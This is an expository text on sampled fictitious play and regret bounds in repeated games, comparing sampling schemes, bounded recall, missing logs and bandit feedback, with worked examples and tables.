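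Even if the leader changed every round in the bottom group, the total loss would be small. Over a million rounds, at 0.001 points each, it is at most 1,000 points, which is √T.

In each of the other groups, hold the flips for all rounds outside the group fixed. Whatever they are, they only shift the interval, and the flips inside the group still have to bring the sum into it. Let ℓ be the group's lower boundary, and divide the differences by ℓ so that each is at least 1. Erdős's theorem then limits the chance of a switch in the group's nth round, and multiplying by the loss $|d|$ gives at most

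$$|d|\cdot\frac{C(|d|/\ell+1)}{\sqrt n}=\frac{C(d^2/\ell+|d|)}{\sqrt n}.$$

Each group's lower boundary $\ell$ is the square of its upper boundary, so $d^2/\ell$ is at most 1. The top group has no such upper boundary, but its differences lie between one half and 2, so the ratio is bounded there too. Summing over the rounds shows that a group with m rounds contributes at most 20C√m.

Because the boundaries come from repeated squaring, few groups cover the whole range. There are at most $\log_2(4\log_2T)$ of them, and even a trillion rounds need only seven. The total is largest when the groups are equal in size, which gives

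$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le 40\,C\,N^2\sqrt{T\log_2(4\log_2T)}.$$

### Opponents who react

This bound covers fixed sequences. It also holds against adaptive opponents because sampled fictitious play meets both of Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's conditions. The learner flips new coins each round, and its action probabilities depend only on the opponents' past moves. Its own past actions don't affect these probabilities because it calculates what every action would have earned against those moves, whichever one it played.

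Opponents can learn from the learner's past choices only about samples it has already discarded. The bound also holds if opponents randomize, because it holds for every outcome of their random draws.

The actual regret can exceed its expected value by chance, but after a million rounds the excess is at most about 0.003 per round with 99 percent confidence. Letting the permitted chance of failure shrink like 1/T², as with the perturbed leader, makes the bound hold with probability one. Sampled fictitious play is therefore Hannan consistent in any game with finitely many actions and bounded payoffs, against any number of opponents.

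### How strong is the guarantee?

As T grows, Li and Tewari's bound on average regret falls almost as fast as any bound can, since $\log_2(4\log_2T)$ barely changes. But their bound grows with the number of actions N as N², while the best possible bound grows as √(ln N). The table compares their bounds on expected average regret with those for exponential weights, for payoffs between −1 and 1. Average regret cannot exceed 2 with these payoffs, so a bound above 2 is uninformative.

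| Rounds | Sampled fictitious play, 2 actions | Sampled fictitious play, 10 actions | Exponential weights, 2 actions | Exponential weights, 10 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 0.98 | above 2 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| 100 million | 0.10 | above 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| 10 billion | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.00003 | 0.00006 |

With two actions, the bound is empty for the first 236,000 rounds or so. With ten actions, it is empty for about 160 million.

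These guarantees are upper bounds, and actual regret can be much lower. On the half-point sequence, sampled fictitious play has an expected regret of about 0.0004 per round after a million rounds, while the bound for payoffs between 0 and 1 is 0.49, more than a thousand times higher. Much of the gap comes from the proof. Its constant C is about three times what a long signed sum requires, and its factor N² comes from treating every pair of actions as the worst pair, although the lead can pass between only one pair in any round.

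### The cost of many actions

Some of the dependence on N is real. Li and Tewari reproduce an example that they learned from Manfred Warmuth and Gergely Neu, and that Warmuth credits to Gábor Lugosi and Neu. It has N actions and lasts 2N rounds, and every payoff is 0 or −1. With four actions it looks like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
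| Action 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Action 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Action 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Action 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In each odd round, only one action avoids the loss, and until then it has the same record as every action below it in the table. Any sample shows the same results for all of them, so the learner picks the right one only by luck. In the next round, that action and all those above it lose. But half the time, the sample includes the round just played, which makes that action look better than everything below it, so the learner picks an action that is about to lose.

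Over the 2N rounds, the learner loses nearly N points in the odd rounds and at least N/2 in the even ones. Always playing the last action would lose only N, so the learner's regret is at least N/2 minus the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is small by comparison. With 1,000 actions, this lower bound is about 492 points over 2,000 rounds, or 0.25 per round. Exponential weights guarantees regret of at most 0.12 per round in the same game, so the sampling rule actually performs worse here, rather than just being harder to analyse.

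The regret that Warmuth describes as linear is linear in the number of actions, with only two rounds per action. This does not contradict Hannan consistency, which fixes the number of actions and lets the number of rounds grow without limit. The example does rule out a bound of order √T times a power of ln N, because at T = 2N the factor multiplying √T must grow at least as fast as √N. Li and Tewari could not extend the construction to longer play, so the true dependence on N may lie anywhere between √N and N².

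### Separate coins for separate actions

The example works because one coin flip per round determines whether that round counts for all actions, so actions with identical records have identical noise. Before Li and Tewari's proof, Warmuth and two colleagues had considered the same rule, under the name "follow the skipping leader", as a fast method for a matrix version of the problem. Their proof techniques failed, and they switched to flipping a separate coin for each action in each round.

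*Follow the Leader with Dropout Perturbations* (van Erven, Kotłowski and Warmuth, 2014) analyses that version. The name comes from dropout, which trains neural networks by switching off random units at each step. When losses are 0 or 1, the learner forgets each action's loss in each round with a fixed probability; for other losses, the probability must depend on the loss. Regret is at most of order $\sqrt{L^*\ln N}+\ln N$, where $L^*$ is the best action's total loss. This is the best possible rate, and this method too needs no tuning. If the rounds are independent draws from one distribution and a single action is better on average than all the others, regret is only of order $\ln N$, however long play lasts.

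Warmuth's explanation is that the separate coins keep an opponent from knowing which action leads. Suppose s actions are tied and the opponent gives each in turn a loss of one point. Under fictitious play with random ties, each loss removes an action from the lead, so the learner is increasingly likely to be playing the next action hit, and it loses about ln s points in total. Under dropout, the learner forgets half the losses, so more actions stay tied for the lead, and it loses at most about 1.4 points in total for any s.

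However, dropout has the practical drawback that the remembered payoffs of different actions come from different rounds, so the learner is no longer best-responding to a sample of what the opponents did. In the road-network problem, an ordinary shortest-path program can find the best route over a sample of whole days, but it can't do so when a separate coin flip for each route decides whether that route's payoff is remembered.

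Another close relative uses coins of a fixed size. In the rule of Devroye, Lugosi and Neu (2013), in *Prediction by Random-Walk Perturbation*, the learner adds or subtracts half a point from each action's total at random in every round and never resets the result. The proof also works by counting changes of leader, and it bounds expected regret by

$$8\sqrt{2T\ln N}+16\ln T+16$$

for losses between 0 and 1. With two actions and a million rounds, this is 0.01 per round, against 0.49 for sampled fictitious play. The noise is independent across actions, which is why N enters only through its logarithm. But the learner must know the scale of the losses in advance, and because it keeps its old flips, the result covers only oblivious opponents.

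In exchange, the learner changes its action only about √(T ln N) times, which helps when switching is penalized. A learner that draws a fresh sample each round switches in about half of all rounds when two actions are nearly tied. Devroye and colleagues bounded only the expected regret and the expected number of switches, leaving open whether both stay low with high probability. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (2018) proves that they do for a modified version that runs the rule in batches.

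### Earlier results on sampling

Economists and statisticians had studied learning from samples of past play long before the 2017 proof, but in narrower settings. *Learning dynamics in games with stochastic perturbations* (Kaniovski and Young, 1995) considers agents who best-respond to incomplete information about past play, whose payoffs vary, and who occasionally make random mistakes. In games with two players and two actions each, play converges with probability one to a point near a stable Nash equilibrium. That result requires both sides to learn this way, so it gives no guarantee against an arbitrary opponent.

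*A Fictitious Play Approach to Large-Scale Optimization* (Lambert, Epelman and Smith, 2003) uses sampling to save computation. It treats each variable of a large optimisation problem as a player and gives all the players the same payoff. Finding an exact best response to everyone's past frequencies can require evaluating every combination of actions, but finding a best response to a few sampled combinations takes little computation. Play converges to equilibrium with probability one if the sample size at step t grows faster than √t. An earlier team had used a version of this method, with one sample per step, to route about 16,500 simulated vehicles through Troy, Michigan.

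Lambert and colleagues treat the noise from sampling as an error that has to fade away, but this noise protects a learner facing an arbitrary opponent. Their learner also samples each player's past moves separately, so it may respond to combinations of moves that never occurred, while Li and Tewari's learner samples whole rounds.

Gilliland and Jung came closest to the general theorem. In 2006 they published a proof that "play against the random past" is Hannan consistent in the matching game, with average regret of order 1/√T. Their learner samples past rounds with replacement, drawing as many as have been played. The number of times each round appears in the sample has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1. In Li and Tewari's altered game, each round counts either twice or not at all, which gives the same mean and a variance of exactly 1, so the two schemes add almost the same amount of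 noise. Gilliland's student Mingfei Li tried to extend the result to choosing between experts whose losses can take any value, but succeeded only for two experts and certain classes of sequences.

Li and Tewari published their theorem in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2018. They asked what the best possible bound for their rule is, and whether another way of sampling whole rounds would achieve the optimal rate. No later work appears to have answered either question or improved on the N² bound.

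## Which ways of sampling lose the guarantee?

Before every move, Li and Tewari's learner flips a fair coin for each past round to decide whether to include it in the sample. A programmer might simplify this by drawing the sample only once or by capping it at a hundred rounds. Both changes break the guarantee, one far worse than the other. Here we assume that the record of past play is complete, so only the sampling can go wrong.

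### Reusing one draw

The simplest shortcut is to flip each round's coin once and keep the result permanently. This does no harm on average against an oblivious opponent, so the proof could use it. But it can fail badly against an adaptive opponent, as Li and Tewari show with a two-action game, whose actions we call Left and Right.

In odd rounds, the opponent makes a move that gives both actions a payoff of 0, and the learner picks the action that leads in its sample. The round adds nothing to either action's total, so the same action still leads in the next round, whichever way the new coin falls. The opponent therefore knows the learner's next pick, and in even round $t$ it makes a move that gives that action a payoff of 0 and the other action $1-0.1^t$.

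The learner can score only when its sample is tied, because it then picks at random and the opponent's forecast may be wrong. The payoffs of 0.99, 0.9999 and so on are chosen to prevent ties. No two are equal and no combination of them cancels out, so a tie can occur only if the sample contains no even rounds. Such a sample is certain in round 2, has probability 1/2 in round 4, 1/4 in round 6, and so on. These probabilities add up to 2, so the learner's total expected payoff stays below 2 however long the game lasts.

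One action or the other earns at least 0.99 in every even round. Over a long game of T rounds, the two actions' totals add up to at least 0.45T, so the better action earns at least 0.225T, and expected regret is at least 0.225T − 2. After 10,000 rounds, the learner's expected total is less than 2 points, while the better action has earned at least 2,250.

The opponent never sees the coin flips, but after seeing one pick it can predict the next, because it knows the two will be the same. Fresh flips before every move prevent it from inferring the next pick this way.

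A learner that redraws its sample only occasionally can lose the guarantee. Suppose it draws a new sample every ten rounds and repeats its pick in between. The opponent can set both actions' payoffs to 0 in the first of the ten rounds, then set the payoff of the action the learner didn't pick to 1 in the remaining nine. The learner earns nothing, while the better fixed action averages at least 0.45 per round.

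A running estimate also reuses old samples, though less visibly. In *A Computationally Efficient Implementation of Fictitious Play for Large-Scale Games*, Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2015) replace the growing samples of Lambert and colleagues' optimisation method with one draw per step, which they blend into a running estimate of every action's payoff. They prove that play still converges to equilibrium, in the same sense as for the older method. That method was built for players with identical payoffs, who have no reason to exploit each other. But a running estimate changes only slightly each round, so the learner nearly always repeats its last pick. In the matching game, an opponent who always played the opposite of that pick could probably hold the learner's average payoff close to zero.

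### A fixed number of rounds

Now suppose the learner draws a new sample before every move, but the sample is always k rounds, however long the record is. Suppose also that the opponent in the matching game picks Left at random in 60 percent of rounds. Left then earns 0.6 on average and Right earns 0.4, so the learner earns 0.2 less on average whenever it picks Right.

With k = 1, the learner copies one random past move. It picks Right 40 percent of the time, and its regret is 0.08 per round. With k = 3, it follows the majority of three sampled moves, picks Right 35 percent of the time, and has a regret of 0.070. With k = 25, it picks Right 15 percent of the time, and its regret is about 0.031. For any fixed k, regret per round doesn't shrink as play continues, because 25 moves sampled from a billion rounds are no more informative than 25 sampled from a thousand.

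A sample of 100 brings the loss down to 0.004. Does that make 100 rounds enough? Only against this opponent, since another may have a bias too small for 100 rounds to reveal. The calculation that follows does not come from the literature, but it needs only the normal approximation to a coin-flip count. If the opponent picks Left with probability 1/2 + δ, a wrong pick costs 2δ. For large k, the sample points the wrong way with probability Φ(−2δ√k), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Writing x for 2δ√k, the average regret is

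$$2\delta\,\Phi(-2\delta\sqrt k)=\frac{x\,\Phi(-x)}{\sqrt k}.$$

The product xΦ(−x) is largest when x is about 0.75, where it equals 0.17. The learner therefore does worst when the opponent's bias is about 0.38/√k, and it then loses about 0.17/√k per round, so halving the worst loss takes four times as many rounds. The worst opponent picks Left 57.5 percent of the time when k = 25, for a loss of 0.034 per round, and 50.4 percent of the time when k = 10,000, for a loss of 0.0017.

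Regret in the matching game can't get much larger than this. With k fixed, the learner's chance of picking Left depends smoothly on the share of Lefts in the record, as it does in smooth fictitious play with a fixed β. By a similar calculation, also not from the literature, average regret is at most about 0.4/√k against any opponent, including an adaptive one. So a learner that uses a fixed-size sample isn't Hannan consistent but still satisfies the weaker ε-version, with ε of order 1/√k, which is a much milder failure than the one caused by reusing a draw.

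Learners that use small samples do worse in games with rare, large losses. Suppose a risky action usually pays 0.1 more than a safe one but pays 20 less once in 100 rounds, so on average it pays about 0.1 less. A sample of 25 rounds has a 78 percent chance of containing no such loss, in which case the learner picks the risky action.

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2026), in *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice*, use much the same scheme as a model of human memory. After t experiences, their agent recalls each one with probability k/t, so it recalls about k of them however many it has had. Its choices can stay random for ever. An agent choosing between a risky option and a safe one, for example, may never settle on the risky one even if it is better, because now and then it recalls only the failures. As k grows, the long-run outcomes approach those of perfect memory. (Their agent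 faces a fixed random environment and learns only about the actions it took, so none of this is a result about regret against an opponent.)

The loss disappears entirely only if the sample keeps growing with the record of past play, as it does in Gilliland and Jung's rule for the matching game. Li and Tewari left open whether their method of sampling with replacement works in every game.

### Only the recent past

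A learner that expects its opponents to change may prefer to look only at the last M rounds, which game theorists call bounded recall. For the most natural rules, making M large does not ensure that the learner does nearly as well as it would with a complete record.

*Online Learning with Bounded Recall* (Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2024) gives a sequence that shows why. The version below uses a window of 300 rounds and a learner that picks whichever action has earned more within the window.

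| Rounds | Payoffs (Left, Right) | Left's lead in the window | Learner earns | Always Left earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–300 | 1, 0 | rises from 0 to 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 301–450 | 0, 1 | falls from 300 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 451–500 | 0, 1 | falls from 0 to −100 | 50 | 0 |
| 501–600 | 1, 0 | stays at −100 | 0 | 100 |
| 601–900 | 0, 0 | rises to 100, then falls to 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner earns about 350 points, depending on how a tie is broken, and the fixed action Left earns 400, so the regret is 1/18 per round. The last 300 rounds clear the window, so the opponent can repeat the whole sequence indefinitely. The regret arises in rounds 301 to 600. When Right starts to succeed, Left's lead falls by two points per round instead of one, because each new success for Right also pushes an old success for Left out of the window. When Left succeeds again, its lead stays the same, because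 each new success replaces an old one. With a complete record, Left would have stayed at least 100 points ahead from round 100 onwards, and the learner would have earned 400.

Randomness does not help here, because leads within the window run to hundreds of points, while keeping a random half of 300 rounds adds about 17 points of noise. Schneider and Vodrahalli prove that, for large M, every learner that is mean-based on its window loses at least 1/18 per round. A mean-based learner almost never plays an action that is clearly behind in the window. Exponential weights and the perturbed leader are mean-based, and so is sampled fictitious play, because its noise is small compared with M. *Adversarial Online Learning with Temporal Feedback Graphs* (2024) states the result for exponential weights with a window of one tenth of the game, where regret grows in proportion to T whatever the learning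 rate. The opponent in these results is oblivious, since the sequence is fixed before play starts.

Schneider and Vodrahalli show that a learning rule cannot guarantee low regret if it uses the same function of the window in each round and ignores the order of the rounds inside it. Suppose the opponent keeps repeating a block of M rounds in which Left succeeds n times and Right succeeds in the rest. Every window then contains exactly n successes for Left, so the learner plays Left with the same probability in every round. If n is clearly below M/2, low regret requires that probability to be close to zero. A low-regret rule of this kind would therefore have to follow the window's majority, but the sequence in the table causes high regret for any rule that does. Uniform sampling ignores order, so the result covers any learner that samples uniformly from a fixed window, whatever the sample size.

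### Better-reply rules

Zapechelnyuk (2008), in *Better-Reply Dynamics with Bounded Recall*, proved that any better-reply rule with bounded recall can lose the guarantee, however long the recall. As Saran and Serrano (2010) explain in *Regret Matching with Finite Memory*, a better-reply rule never plays an action with zero or negative regret when some action has positive regret over the window. Regret matching and best-responding to the whole window both meet this condition. Exponential weights doesn't, because it gives every action some probability, and neither does sampled fictitious play, because an unlucky sample can favour an action with negative regret. Zapechelnyuk's theorem therefore doesn't cover sampling from a window, and the argument that such sampling loses the guarantee rests on Schneider and Vodrahalli.

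In Zapechelnyuk's counterexample, the learner has two actions and the opponent has three. The opponent best-responds to the learner's average play over the last M rounds. For every better-reply rule and every sufficiently large M, there is an opening history such that, from some round onwards, the learner's regret over the last M rounds exceeds a fixed positive level with at least a fixed positive probability. The opponent uses fictitious play with a limited memory and does not try to exploit the learner, so two learners with limited memories could produce this failure between them.

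### Restarting instead of sliding

A learner that remembers at most M rounds can still have low regret if it restarts with an empty memory every M rounds. Within each block, a low-regret rule earns nearly as much as any fixed action would have, including the action that turns out best over the whole game. Adding up the blocks gives an average regret no higher than the rule's guarantee for a game of M rounds. For exponential weights this is of order √((ln N)/M). The argument works for any low-regret rule, including sampled fictitious play on the rounds since the last restart, though Li and Tewari's bound for that rule is much weaker.

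No rule that sees only the last M rounds can improve on the order of √((ln N)/M), as Schneider and Vodrahalli also prove. M rounds are too few to tell a fair coin from one with a bias of about 1/√M, and an opponent can follow them with M blank rounds that erase whatever the learner picked up. So no learner with a fixed window is Hannan consistent in the strict sense. (A language model with a fixed context window is a learner of this kind, as they point out.)

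A learner that restarts periodically plays badly just after each restart. Schneider and Vodrahalli instead have the learner pick a random starting point among the last M rounds before every move and run its low-regret rule on everything since then. This achieves the same rate. The most recent round is always included, but the oldest round in the window is included only with probability 1/M, so recent rounds carry far more weight than old ones.

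A window can do better than the complete record when payoffs change over time, even though the complete record has the better guarantee. In simulations of 1,000 rounds in which one action's average payoff rose and fell periodically, Schneider and Vodrahalli found that rules with a window of 150 rounds beat those with the complete record because they could respond quickly to the recent past. On their own hard sequence, exponential weights ended with large positive regret on a sliding window and near-zero regret on the complete record, while the two restart rules ended with large negative regret. Li and Tewari also suggested biasing the sample towards recent rounds in changing environments, but proved nothing about it.

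### More or less than half

The fair coin in Li and Tewari's rule is a convenient choice, and other coins work too. Let each past round enter the sample with probability α. At α = 1 the learner is using fictitious play, and at α = 0 every sample is empty and it picks at random, so the guarantee fails at both ends. For any α in between, and payoffs of −1, 0 or 1, Li and Tewari prove that in a long enough game

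$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le\frac{40N^2Q_\alpha}{\alpha}\sqrt T,\qquad Q_\alpha=\frac{e}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}.$$

Average regret therefore vanishes for every fixed α strictly between 0 and 1, but the bound grows without limit as α approaches 0 or 1.

| α | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bound relative to α = 0.5 | 251 | 8.3 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 2.5 |

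The bound is lowest at α = 3/4, but this is weak evidence for keeping three quarters of the record, since actual regret may be far below the bound at every α. The proof covers oblivious opponents, and it extends to adaptive ones by the same argument as before if the learner flips new coins each round. Li and Tewari did not extend the proof to payoffs of every size, though the result seems likely to hold for those too.

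The guarantee fails when α is near 1 because sampling adds too little noise, and when α is near 0 because it adds too much. If two actions differ by one point in each of 100 rounds, sampling half the rounds (α = 0.5) adds noise of about 10 points to the lead, measured on the scale of the full record. At α = 0.99 the noise is about 1 point, which gives little protection against an opponent who keeps the record balanced. At α = 0.01 it is about 100 points, enough to hide the lead of an action that won every round.

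As the record grows, α has to stay away from both 0 and 1. If α shrinks like k/t, the sample always contains about k rounds, which causes the losses described above. A learner that drops only a fixed number of rounds also loses the guarantee. On the half-point sequence that defeats fictitious play, a learner that omits about 25 random rounds, however long the record, picks the leading side with probability 0.54. The leading side always loses, so the learner's average stays at 0.46, below the benchmark's 0.5.

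### Young's adaptive play

A well-known theory in economics depends on small samples from a short window, even though this combines two of these defects. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) asked how a population can settle on a convention, such as driving on one side of the road, without any common plan. In his model, called adaptive play, different players meet in each round of a coordination game. Each player best-responds to a random sample of what others did in recent rounds, and occasionally someone makes a mistake.

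If players make no mistakes and the sample is small enough relative to the window, play settles on a pure Nash equilibrium, one in which nobody randomizes, in any weakly acyclic game. In these games, from every combination of actions, some chain of best responses by one player at a time leads to such an equilibrium. The sample must be small so that it can break up cycles. Two players who want to match but keep switching at the same time will sooner or later draw samples that favour the same action. If this continues long enough for that action to fill the window, every later sample will contain only that action, and both players will keep choosing it.

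Mistakes make every convention temporary, but some last longer than others. *Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young, 1996) defines a state as stochastically stable if the long-run share of time that play spends in it stays above zero as the error rate falls to zero. In a coordination game, typically only one convention is stochastically stable.

For example, suppose two hunters each choose stag or hare. A stag pays 4 to each if both hunt it and nothing to a hunter who tries alone, while a hare always pays 3. Stag is the best response only if more than three quarters of the sampled moves were stag, which for a sample of nine means at least seven. A population that hunts hare therefore needs seven mistakes in recent memory before anyone could have reason to switch, but a population that hunts stag needs only three. When mistakes are rare, seven together are vastly less likely than three,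 so the population hunts hare almost all the time. Everyone earns 3 when they could earn 4. (Nobody has any regret, since a lone stag hunter would have earned nothing.)

Sampling can have this effect even without mistakes. In sampling best-response dynamics, each member of a large population best-responds to a few randomly chosen moves by others. With samples of two, a player hunts stag only if both sampled moves were stag, so if everyone revises at once, a share x of stag hunters becomes x². A share of 90 percent falls to 81, 66, 43 and then 19 percent, even though at 90 percent the average payoff is 3.6 for stag and 3 for hare.

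None of this protects a single player against outsiders, and Young's theory is not meant to. In the matching game, a lone learner with a sample of nine would keep losing 0.053 per round to the opponent who picks Left 60 percent of the time.

Saran and Serrano find a similar trade-off for Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure for reaching correlated equilibria. In games where chains of better replies always lead to a pure Nash equilibrium, play reaches one in finite time and stays there if all players use the procedure with only the last m rounds in memory. With unlimited memory, Hart and Mas-Colell proved only that the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria. But Saran and Serrano also give a game with a single correlated equilibrium where, for any finite m, the frequencies can concentrate on a combination of actions that this equilibrium never uses. At least one player must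 then have lasting swap regret.

### The schemes compared

| How the learner uses a complete record | Conditions | Average regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh random half before every move | Finitely many actions, bounded payoffs, any opponent | Vanishes |
| Random half, each coin flipped once and kept | Oblivious opponent | Vanishes in expectation |
| Random half, each coin flipped once and kept | Adaptive opponent | Can stay near 0.225 or higher |
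| Fresh sample, fixed inclusion probability between 0 and 1 | Payoffs of −1, 0 or 1 | Vanishes, but the bound blows up near 0 and 1 |
| Fresh draws with replacement, as many as past rounds | Matching game | Vanishes; open for games in general |
| Fresh sample of fixed size k | Matching game | Up to about 0.17/√k against a biased coin, and at most about 0.4/√k against anyone |
| Uniform sample from the last M rounds | Large M, even with an oblivious opponent | Does not vanish, however large M is |
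| Better-reply rule on the last M rounds | Opponent uses fictitious play with the same recall | Can stay above a fixed level |
| Low-regret rule restarted every M rounds | Any opponent, exponential weights | At most of order √((ln N)/M), the best rate for a window of M |
| Adaptive play | All players use it, mistakes are rare | No guarantee; the theory predicts which convention lasts |

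## What if the log is incomplete?

All the schemes compared above start from a complete record, but real logs often have gaps, and the reason for a gap usually matters more than its size. Some rounds may be missing, the log may hold the learner's payoffs but not the opponents' moves, or other players may have produced the log in games the learner never joined.

### Rounds missing at random

Finding out what the opponents did may cost money. In label-efficient prediction, the learner picks an action and then decides whether to look up the outcome, which it otherwise never learns. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, proved that such a learner can be Hannan consistent even if the number of rounds it looks up grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number played.

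The learner runs exponential weights and decides what to look up with a biased coin. Each action starts with a weight of 1, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In every round, the learner

1. picks an action with probability proportional to its weight;
2. flips a coin that lands heads with probability ε;
3. on heads, looks up the opponents' moves, works out each action's loss ℓ(a), which is 1 minus its payoff, and multiplies that action's weight by $e^{-\eta\,\ell(a)/\varepsilon}$. On tails, it leaves the weights alone.

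Dividing by ε is a form of importance weighting. If ε is 0.01, the learner sees about one round in 100 and counts it 100 times, so its estimate of each action's total loss is correct on average. (While ε is the same in every round, the division only rescales the learning rate η. It becomes essential when some rounds or actions are more likely to be observed than others.)

If the learner saw every round, its expected regret would be at most ηT/2 + (ln N)/η. The noise in the estimates raises the first term to ηT/(2ε). With the best choice of η, and with m = εT for the expected number of observed rounds, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi obtain

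$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_T]}{T}\le\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}}.$$

The bound does not depend on the length of the game. With ten actions and 1,000 observed rounds, it is 0.068 whether the game lasted ten thousand rounds or a billion.

No learner can improve much on this. As with a window of m rounds, m observations are too few to detect a bias of order 1/√m, and in the matching game an opponent with such a bias can keep the learner's average regret at 0.14/√m or more. A learner can do better with enough queries of a more informative kind, which tell it before it moves which action is best in the current round. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) shows that with k such queries, and feedback only in the queried rounds, average regret is at most of order $T(\ln N)/k^2$ once k is large enough. For two actions and a million rounds, this is better than the usual rate from about 7,000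 queries upwards.

The bound above assumes that the learner knows T. If play never ends, the learner divides time into blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on, and restarts in each. After n rounds there have been about $\log_2 n$ blocks, and the number of lookups per block needs to grow only slightly faster than the logarithm of the block's number. In total, the lookups must grow faster than $\log n\cdot\log\log n$. With logarithms to base 2, that product is about 86 after a million rounds and 147 after a billion. Hannan consistency allows so few lookups because it requires average regret to approach zero, but not at any particular rate. With 86 observed rounds and two actions, the bound on average regret is still 0.13.

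This also works against adaptive opponents, provided they can't tell in advance which rounds the learner will look up. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also describe a lazy version that repeats its last action until the next lookup. Its bound holds only for oblivious opponents, since an adaptive one can exploit repeated actions, just as it can exploit reused samples.

Sampled fictitious play also remains Hannan consistent when the log has random gaps. Suppose each round is logged with the same fixed probability, and the learner draws a fresh random half of the log before every move. We can treat an unlogged round as one in which every action had a payoff of 0, and Li and Tewari's theorem covers that sequence of payoffs like any other. Neither player knows whether the current round will be logged, so in a long game, regret over the logged rounds divided by the logging probability is close to true regret.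 Best-responding to the whole log is not enough, because each round's inclusion is then randomized only once, and an adaptive opponent can exploit that.

### Rounds missing for a reason

Suppose the opponent in the matching game plays Left at random in 60 percent of rounds, and the log keeps every Right but only half of the Lefts. After 100 rounds, the log holds about 40 Rights and 30 Lefts. The best response to the log is Right, which earns 0.4 per round, while Left would earn 0.6. The learner loses 0.2 per round forever, and a longer log makes the mistake more certain. Drawing random halves of the log doesn't help, because the halves have the same bias.

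If the learner knows the logging probabilities, it can restore the ratio of 60 to 40 by counting each logged Left twice. Otherwise, it can't detect the bias from the log, because an unbiased log of an opponent who plays Left 43 percent of the time would look the same. If the log omits every Left, no weighting can correct the ratio.

Selection can also depend on the learner's own results. Suppose it stores only its successes, picks at random until it has one, and then best-responds to the store. If its first success comes from Right, which happens 40 percent of the time, it then plays only Right, stores only Rights, and never finds out that Left is better. If it stores only its failures, each failure moves its best response towards the other action, so the store stays balanced. In the long run, it plays Left in 60 percent of rounds and averages 0.52, a regret of 0.08.

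The worst case is an opponent who knows which rounds will be logged. Suppose one round in ten is logged, and the opponent plays Left in those rounds and Right in all the others. The log then contains only Lefts. A learner who trusts it plays Left and earns an average of 0.1 per round, while always playing Right would have earned 0.9.

A learner can choose which rounds to observe and still keep its worst-case guarantee. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023), the learner varies its probability of looking up an outcome from round to round and corrects for that known probability. When one expert is better on average than all the others, it needs only about √T lookups over T rounds. In simulations with 225 experts and 50,000 rounds, its regret was slightly higher than that of a learner that saw every outcome, although it looked up far fewer.

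### Only the learner's own payoff

Many logs record what the learner did and what it earned, but not what its other moves would have earned. Computer scientists call this bandit feedback, after the gambler who learns only what the chosen slot machine pays. In the matching game, a learner who knows the rules can work out the opponent's move from its own payoff, and from that what its other move would have earned. It may not be able to do this if it doesn't know the rules, or if several of the opponent's moves would have given it the same payoff.

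Fictitious play and its sampled version both require the payoff that every action would have earned. A learner without this information might compare the average logged payoffs instead. Suppose a safe action always yields 0.5, while a risky one yields 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The learner tries each once. With probability 0.4, the risky action yields 0 and the learner never tries it again, so it earns 0.1 less per round than the risky action would have yielded on average. A random half of the log contains either that one failure or no information about the risky action.

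Importance weights repair this if the learner keeps trying every action. Let p(a) be the probability with which it picks action a. After the round, it records

$$\hat u(a)=\begin{cases}u(a)/p(a)&\text{if it played }a,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If an action pays 0.6 and the learner chooses it with probability 0.1, the learner records 6 in about one round out of ten and 0 in the others, which averages to the correct 0.6. With a probability of 0.001, a single entry would be 600, and entries that large would dominate the comparison. To limit their size, the learner explores by ignoring its rule with a small probability ε and picking an action uniformly at random. Each of the N actions then has a probability of at least ε/N, so no entry exceeds N/ε times the highest payoff.

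Hartline shows that this turns any rule with a suitable guarantee for full information into one for bandit feedback. The guarantee has to hold for every sequence of payoffs, because the learner's changing probabilities affect the recorded estimates. Those estimates are therefore not independent draws from one distribution, even if the true payoffs are. With exponential weights, the result is a version of the Exp3 algorithm. The simple proof gives an average regret of order $(N\ln N/T)^{1/3}$, and the original analysis by Auer and colleagues gives at most $2.63\sqrt{(N\ln N)/T}$ for payoffs between 0 and 1.

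Here are the bounds on expected average regret for ten actions and a million rounds.

| What the learner sees | Bound |
| --- | --- |
| Every action's payoff, in every round | 0.003 |
| Every action's payoff, in a random 10 percent of rounds | 0.007 |
| Only its own action's payoff, in every round | 0.013 |
| Every action's payoff, in a random 0.1 percent of rounds | 0.068 |

A sampling rule doesn't compute the probabilities that importance weighting requires. The learner can instead use only the exploration rounds as data, because it explores each action with known probability ε/N. If it runs sampled fictitious play on those records, its average regret falls to about ε or less, and vanishes if ε shrinks slowly enough.

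Feedback can be even less informative. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe a seller who learns only whether a customer bought at the posted price, not how much the customer would have paid. In another example, a sorter either sends each apple to market or cuts it open to check for rot. A cut apple cannot be sold, but the sorter learns only from the apples it cuts, so it must sometimes cut apples that look good. Hannan consistency is still possible here, because the sorter can work out the loss of both actions whenever it cuts an apple. More generally, it is possible whenever one can write each action's loss as a fixed weighted sum of the signals that the actions produce.

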